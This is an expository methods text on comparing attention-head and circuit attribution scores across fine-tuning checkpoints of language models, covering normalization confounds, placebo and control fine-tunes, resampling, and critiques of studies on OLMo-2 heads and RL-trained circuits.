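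No normalization corrects a rotated readout, because the rotation can raise one head's score and lower another's. When norms grow unevenly, the normalized score depends on which components are in the denominator. If all the heads' writes grow by a factor of 1.4 and the MLPs' writes do not grow, each head's share of the heads' total DLA stays the same, but its share of the combined total for heads and MLPs rises.

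### Head scores across the training stages of OLMo-2

OLMo-2 is a family of open language models with public checkpoints after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training with DPO, and then reinforcement learning, which produces the Instruct model. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) scored all 1,024 heads of the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage. It used six measures of head inactivity, such as a small average output or a large share of attention on the first token, each with and without division by the layer's average.

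They introduced the division because raw scores vary widely between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value vector with a norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer but the smallest in the last. They take head outputs before the output matrix is applied, so moving a scaling factor from the output matrix to the value matrix changes those outputs without changing the function the model computes. Dividing by the layer's average removes that factor only if all heads in the layer share it.

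Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the distributions of scores hardly changed during post-training, and they conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves how attention heads behave. They compared the distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which for two lists of equal length is the average difference between the scores after sorting each list. Sorting discards which head each score came from, so if fine-tuning only swapped the scores of an active and an inactive head, the distance would be zero. The result therefore supports the claim that the number of heads with large or small scores hardly changed, but not that each head kept its role.

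The same paper measured how many heads can be set to zero before accuracy drops by more than 1%. The table gives the best result among all measures except attention to the first token. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande tests understanding of pronouns.

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 8.3% | 19.0% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| PIQA | 22.7% | 20.1% | 15.9% | 26.8% |
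| WinoGrande | 16.1% | 19.0% | 16.9% | 20.9% |

On MMLU, the share of removable heads more than doubles after the first stage, although the distributions of scores are nearly the same. The best measure on MMLU, the average size of a head's output divided by the layer's average, is the same at all four stages, so a switch of measure cannot explain the increase. Fine-tuning may widen the margin between the chosen answer and the others, which would make removing a head less likely to change the answer even if its effect in logits is the same. Alternatively, later layers may depend less on the heads with small outputs. Accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the logit difference and its gap could.

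PIQA shows no steady trend, and on MMLU the share fell from 17.1% to 11.0% between the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so the increase is not a general effect of post-training either. Whether post-training appears to make more heads redundant depends on the test and the model family. The claim that it leaves heads unchanged rests on a measure that does not track individual heads.

### What to report

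No single normalization covers all the confounds, so it is best to report four results together for each checkpoint.

1. **The raw scores in logits, with the clean and corrupted logit differences.** Readers can compute the gap and both fractions from these, and can see at once whether the gap is too small to divide by.
2. **The fraction of the gap, as the average score divided by the average gap.** This is the best main result for most questions about whether a head does more or less of a task, because it removes uniform logit rescaling and constant preferences for one answer.
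3. **The share of total absolute attribution over the whole model, with the total.** It responds to changes in the other heads, and it removes a gradient error that all heads share, which the fraction of the gap does not.
4. **The head's position in a null distribution from the same checkpoint.** The percentage of random heads from the same layer with a higher score is more robust than a number of standard deviations.

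Ranks are worth adding only if the claim is about the order of the scores. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends collecting several metrics for every patching experiment in one table, with at least one roughly linear in the logits, because most patching effects add up in logits but not in probabilities.

Researchers should choose which measure is the main result before they see the scores, because in the example that choice determines whether the head's score rises or falls. A full account would report that the head's effect grew from 0.8 to 1.5 logits, that its fraction of the model's response to the changed name fell from 40% to 30%, and that its share of the total attribution rose from 20% to 25% because the heads that oppose the answer became weaker. The claim that fine-tuning "strengthened" the head is then true of its effect in logits but false of its fraction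 of the response. If the base model's gap had been only 0.2, the researcher should leave out that fraction and limit the claim to logits.

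## Testing whether a remaining difference is real

Suppose that after all these checks, the head in the last example still accounts for only 30% of the clean-corrupted gap, down from 40% in the base model. To test whether training on the task caused the drop, a researcher can rescale the base model's activations, rescale its logits, fine-tune it on other data, and repeat the scoring with other prompts and settings. The table shows invented results for the modified models.

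| Model | Score of the head | Gap | Fraction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.8 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Base, every write doubled | 0.8 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Base, logits multiplied by 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 40% |
| Base, fine-tuned on other data | 0.95 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Base, fine-tuned on the task | 1.5 | 5.0 | 30% |

Here, neither rescaling changes the fraction, and training on other data lowers it by only 2 points, so most of the fall must have another cause.

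### A placebo that leaves the outputs unchanged

Any function-preserving rewrite can serve as a placebo. The researcher applies it to a copy of the base model, confirms that the copy gives the same log probabilities as the original, and runs the whole scoring pipeline on both, including any thresholds and normalizations. For the rewrite that multiplies every write by k, a factor of 2 is convenient because doubling a floating-point number requires no rounding. Much larger factors can cause overflow. The largest activation in Qwen2.5-7B is about 13,000, and eight times that exceeds 65,504, the maximum in the 16-bit format fp16.

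If the two copies get different scores, the pipeline is responding to something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. The cause may be a missing normalization scale, activations stored from the wrong copy, or a fixed cut-off on activation size. The researcher should fix this before comparing the real checkpoints. If the scores agree, the pipeline passes only for that rewrite. Moving a factor between the value and output matrices needs its own test, as does moving one between the final gain and the unembedding. A pipeline that passes every test may still have different gradient errors in the two real checkpoints, which the tests can't detect because these rewrites don't change the error.

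A pipeline that never detects change would also pass. To rule this out, the researcher can swap the weights of two heads that are in the same layer but have very different scores. The model's outputs stay the same, but a comparison that tracks individual heads should show two large changes. A comparison of sorted scores, like the one on OLMo-2, will show no change.

### A placebo for confidence

For the confidence placebo, the researcher multiplies all the base model's logits by a number t just before computing the metric. This changes only the model's confidence, leaving its heads and top token the same. The researcher chooses t so that the base model's average gap matches the fine-tuned model's, which gives t = 2.5 in the example. Rescaling raises the base model's raw score from 0.8 to 2.0. The fine-tuned model's raw score of 1.5 is therefore 25% below the rescaled base score, although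 it is 88% above the original.

If the placebo reproduces the whole observed change, the scores provide no evidence that the heads changed, though they don't prove that the heads stayed the same. If the placebo moves the scores in the opposite direction, the uncorrected comparison has understated the change. Training can sharpen some predictions more than others, so with a metric based on probability or loss, it is safer to choose t separately for each group of prompts on which the two models' confidence differs by a similar amount.

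### A control fine-tune

Neither placebo measures how much any further training would change the scores. To measure this, the researcher fine-tunes a second copy of the base model on different data, keeping the number of steps, learning-rate schedule and trainable weights the same. Baroni and colleagues used a control like this when they ran an ordinary fine-tune of GPT-2. Training the copy on the original pretraining data shows the effect of continued training alone. Training it on unrelated data in the same format, such as chat messages on other topics, shows the combined effect of continued training and the format.

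If the control fine-tune changes the head's score as much as the task fine-tune does, learning the task probably didn't cause the change, even though the head may really have changed. If the control fine-tune doesn't change the score, the researcher should check how much it changed the model's weights. A model that already fits the control data may hardly change in the same number of steps, and a stable score would then be weak evidence that learning the task caused the difference.

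One control run is only one draw from the possible outcomes. With three control runs, the p-value can't fall below 1/4, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 control runs. For reinforcement learning, a useful control keeps the sampling and the update rule but assigns the rewards at random.

### Scoring again with other prompts and settings

The standard way to measure sampling error is to draw prompt pairs at random with replacement, recompute the average scores, the gaps and the difference between the checkpoints, and repeat about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval. Each draw should use the same prompts for both checkpoints, because much of the variation between prompts then cancels.

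Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much this pairing helps in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They measured how far mathematics, code and logic tasks depend on the same components, with 100 meaning that all three depend on them in the same proportions. Over seven random samples of prompts, one version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 81.1 (standard error 4.2) and another 68.9 (standard error 3.8). If the two averages were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 5.7. Comparing the models on the same samples gave a difference of 12.3 with a standard error of 3.1, although one of the seven samples gave a difference in the opposite direction.

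Confidence intervals are misleading for heads chosen because they changed the most. Even if no head in GPT-2 small has changed, about 7 of its 144 heads will show a difference significant at the 5% level. Choosing heads on half the prompts and testing them on the other half avoids this.

Resampling prompts from one template doesn't show whether the result holds for other templates. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that circuits identified with one template don't always carry over to paraphrases. The researcher should repeat the comparison with other templates and corruptions and, for EAP-IG, with more points along the path. The results should be reported as a range, because the researcher chose the settings rather than sampling them at random.

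Scores can change a lot within one model when only the prompts change. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored more than 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, one for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. Sun linked two kinds if their scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.6, which produced about five separate groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number, although order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also depended on the order, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. A rank correlation below 0.6 between two checkpoints could therefore come entirely from a different mix of prompts.

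Even with the same mix, noise limits how high the correlation between checkpoints can be. To estimate the limit, the researcher can split the prompts into random halves and correlate the two halves' scores within each checkpoint. If this split-half correlation is 0.8 in the base model and 0.7 in the fine-tuned one, and the errors are independent, two checkpoints with identical true scores would correlate at about √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.75 when scored on different halves. An observed correlation of 0.6 between the checkpoints would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.8.

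### Whether the change is specific to the task

A difference that passes all four controls may still have little to do with the task under study. Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of one task and specific to that task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of components (heads and MLPs), and defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half the examples. They zeroed the circuit's outputs and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap in the table is how much more accuracy a task loses when they zero its own circuit instead of another task's.

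| Units and scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit in the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were therefore consistent but hardly specific. On most tasks, removing them still did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLPs and three heads, one of which attended mostly to the first token.

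Looking only at components in one of the two circuits but not the other usually did not help, because removing them damaged other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was the exception. When its components were removed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

Scoring the same heads on at least one unrelated task, before and after fine-tuning, helps show whether a change is specific to the original task. If a head's fraction of the gap falls by 10 points on both addition and the indirect-object task, the change is probably general. Overlap between circuits needs a baseline too. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so an overlap of 0.6 between the circuits before and after fine-tuning would be weak evidence that the model still solves the task in the same way.

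### A published claim about reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* is a good test case for these controls, because its main claim depends on the size of attribution scores. It reports that online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on answers it generates during training, makes the connections inside the model stronger on average and spreads their strength more evenly. It reports weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand.

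The study compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair consisting of one model before and after training. The training was online reinforcement learning for three pairs and DPO for the fourth. For each pair and each of three mathematics datasets, the study kept questions that both models answered correctly with solutions of similar length. It cut the solutions to a fixed fraction of the average length (3%, 10%, 30% or 50%) and computed each model's average loss on its own truncated solutions. Every combination of pair, dataset and fraction used 100 questions.

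The study scored the connections between whole attention layers and MLPs using EAP with a zero baseline and this loss as the metric. Mean strength is the average absolute score. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme scores dominate. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. The study measured diversity as the entropy of a histogram of all the absolute scores. The table shows the changes with solutions cut to 10%.

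| Pair and training method | Mean strength: MATH | College Math | GSM8K | Kurtosis: MATH | College Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, online | +19% | −2% | +5% | −38% | −17% | −39% |
| Mistral, online | +14% | +10% | +12% | −32% | −31% | −27% |
| Distilled-Qwen, online | +24% | +12% | +15% | −28% | −23% | −27% |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −1% | 0% | 0% | −11% | −13% | −13% |

Across all lengths, mean strength rose in 26 of the 30 comparisons for online reinforcement learning. All four exceptions were in DeepSeek-Math. On College Math, its mean strength fell by 6%, 2% and 0.5% at the three shorter lengths and rose by 2% at the longest. On GSM8K, it fell by 10% at the shortest length. Kurtosis fell in 27 of the 30 comparisons, and the three exceptions were Mistral's results at the shortest length. Entropy rose in 24 comparisons. The study describes the pattern as robust because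 the exceptions become rarer with longer text. But its table gives no error margins, so it is unclear whether changes of 2% exceed the sampling error.

The contrast between DPO and online training is weaker than it first appears. The study reports that kurtosis fell in all 11 DPO comparisons, so DPO also spread the scores more evenly. DPO differs from online training mainly in entropy and in mean strength, which changed by −5% to +3% under DPO. DPO is also the only method the study tested on the Qwen2.5 pair, so the difference could come from the starting model instead of the training method.

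### What strength and kurtosis respond to

Multiplying all scores by the same number changes their mean strength but not their kurtosis. Take the scores (4, −1, −1, −1, −1). Their mean strength is 1.6. Their average fourth power is 52 and their average square is 4, so their kurtosis is 52/4² − 3 = 0.25. If every score is multiplied by 1.2, the mean strength rises to 1.92, but the kurtosis stays at 0.25 because the average fourth power and the square of the average square both grow by a factor of 1.2⁴. The scores (3, 1, 0, −2, −2) also have a mean strength of 1.6, but their kurtosis is about −1.24 because no single score dominates.

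A common factor could thus explain the rise in mean strength but not the fall in kurtosis. Such a factor could come from a change in the model's confidence, because the metric is the loss, but not from uniform growth of activations, which cancels in gradient scores. As in the earlier two-token example, a sharper model has smaller gradients on tokens that are easy to predict, which probably make up most of a worked solution. But it can have larger gradients on the few uncertain tokens, where gradients are already largest. We therefore can't tell without measuring whether sharpening would raise or lower the mean strength.

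In Mistral's results, the score depends strongly on the text. On MATH, the mean strength before reinforcement learning was 0.00000095 with the shortest text and 0.00068, about 700 times as high, with the next length. This is most likely because the model is almost certain of its first few tokens, so the loss has almost no gradient. With the shortest text, the strength nearly quadrupled after training. A rise in the probability of a wrong opening token from 0.0001 to 0.0004 could by itself produce such an increase, even if the model still used the same connections in the same way.

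Changes in confidence affect kurtosis less, but they can still affect it. The study computes kurtosis for each question before averaging, so a factor that multiplies all the scores on one question cancels. However, each score sums contributions from many tokens. If sharpening enlarges the gradient on uncertain tokens and reduces it on easy ones, the scores of connections that matter for the uncertain tokens rise relative to the others, which can change the kurtosis. Uneven growth of the writes can also change it.

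The kurtosis values are so high that a few connections must dominate. If m of n connections have equally large scores of mixed sign and the rest score zero, the kurtosis is about n/m − 3. A fall from 303 to 189, as in DeepSeek-Math on MATH with the longest text, would then mean about 60% more dominant connections. That increase may amount to only a few connections, so it is weak support for the study's view that training activates many dormant pathways.

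The study also includes an experiment meant to show that the changes in the scores cause better performance. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0, where a higher temperature makes sampling more random. The model trained at 0.6 reached 51.2% accuracy and showed larger rises in mean strength and entropy during the middle of training, while the model trained at 1.0 stalled at about 36.5%. But the experiment varied the sampling temperature rather than directly changing the connections. The lower temperature may have helped the model learn, and the stronger scores may have been a by-product of that learning or of a change in confidence.

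### A replication with the same score

Tan and colleagues repeated the three measurements on four models they trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. The models differed in whether training penalized the model when different tasks depended on the same components, and in whether it included a term to keep the model close to the original. They compared each model with the original on mathematics, code and logic questions that both answered correctly.

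Mean strength rose in all 12 comparisons, by 5% to 138%, and kurtosis fell in all 12. The entropy result did not replicate; entropy fell in 9 of the 12. On the mathematics questions, entropy fell from 0.271 in the original model to 0.008 after ordinary reinforcement learning but only to 0.219 with the penalty, although both trained models were more accurate than the original.

The definition of the entropy measure may explain this instability. If the histogram's bins run from zero to the largest score, one extreme score can put almost all the others in a single bin. For example, 90 scores of 0.5 and 10 scores of 4, sorted into ten bins, have an entropy of 0.33. Adding a single score of 100 lowers the entropy to 0.06.

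The 12 successes are good evidence that the first two measurements are repeatable, and they extend the result to code and logic. But they are far from 12 independent tests, because all four models share their starting weights, training data and random seed. More importantly, a replication that uses the same score can't rule out a confound in that score. If reinforcement learning changes confidence in similar ways in different models, and the score depends on confidence, every replication will show the same effect.

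Tan and colleagues argue that strong activation doesn't show that a component controls the gain from training. Their alternative measure fixes a correct answer for each question, and divides a component's effect on the log likelihood of that answer by the log likelihood itself:

control = (gradient of the log likelihood · write) / log likelihood.

Using a fixed answer is a clear improvement because it prevents differences in the models' own text from affecting the result. But the numerator is still a gradient score with a zero baseline, and the division does not remove the effect of confidence. In the two-token example with an original logit difference of 2, doubling the logits raises the size of the gradient divided by the log probability from 0.94 to 1.98.

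Tan and colleagues' measure of how much tasks depend on the same components is unaffected by a factor common to all tasks, but it can change if confidence rises more on one type of task than on others. They tested for this by scaling each task's vector of control values to the same length. The penalty still reduced the overlap by 7.6 points, with an error of 2.1, and it did so in all seven prompt samples. The claim about mean strength needs the same kind of check.

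### Checks that could separate the explanations

The most useful check would be to score both models on the same text. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH with the longest text, the mean strength on each model's own solutions was 0.00056 for the original model and 0.00060 for the trained model. If the original model also scored 0.00060 on the trained model's solutions, and the trained model scored 0.00056 on the original's, the text would explain the whole difference. However, each model may have larger gradients on the other's text because it assigns that text lower probability. Averaging each model's results over both texts reduces this problem.

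The confidence placebo would test the other main explanation. It would multiply the original model's logits by a factor t, chosen so that the model's average entropy matches the trained model's on the same text. If this reproduced the rise in mean strength, the rise would not be evidence of stronger pathways. If it also lowered the kurtosis by about as much as training did, the lower kurtosis would not support the claim of a more even spread either.

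A researcher could test the contrast between training methods by training copies of one model with online reinforcement learning, with DPO, and with online reinforcement learning on random rewards. If mean strength rose as much with random rewards as with real ones, learning to solve the problems could not be the cause of the rise.

Removing connections exactly would test the gradient approximation, which may be poor here because zeroing a whole layer's write is a large change. A 30-layer model has about 1,800 connections between its layers at this level of detail, so removing the strongest 20 and a random 50 in each model is practical. Identifying the connections that dominate the kurtosis would also help, as would repeating the analysis without the first token, where activations can be unusually large.

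### Circuits during fine-tuning and pretraining

A factor common to all scores doesn't affect studies that only select the top-scoring connections, but these studies need other controls. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five arithmetic tasks it initially did badly on. They scored connections with EAP-IG at the start and at ten later checkpoints, keeping the top 5% as the circuit. In the three tasks they highlight, the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by rewiring existing components, whereas Prakash and colleagues had found that fine-tuning mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

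A higher rate of change for connections is partly built into the method. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If a component has ten connections in the circuit and nine are replaced, 90% of its connections have changed but the component still counts as unchanged. Random errors near the 5% cut-off would have a similar effect. The researcher could measure this by comparing circuits from two sets of prompts at one checkpoint. If connections also change two to three times as much as components in that comparison, the ratio is not evidence about fine-tuning.

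Wang and colleagues already have some of the data this check requires. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, for example by changing a number or an operator, and measured how many connections stayed in the circuit. The pretrained model's circuits were much more stable than those of a randomly initialized one, which shows that the method detects structure created by training. The same measurements could provide the noise level for changes between checkpoints. The number of changes also fell as fine-tuning progressed. Constant noise would not produce that decline, so some of the early changes probably come from training. However, EAP-IG's error may also have changed as the model's performance improved, and only exact patching at several checkpoints could test this.

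Li and Subramani measured how much of each example's circuit recurred across examples during the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. This share was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. This could mean that the model first uses one general method and later adapts it to each example. But the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so the early circuits may not perform the task at all. Their top components could be those that affect every output, which would make them the same in every example. Measuring recurrence across examples from different tasks at each checkpoint would test this. If early circuits recur as much between addition and factual questions as within addition, their consistency is not evidence of an early mechanism for addition.
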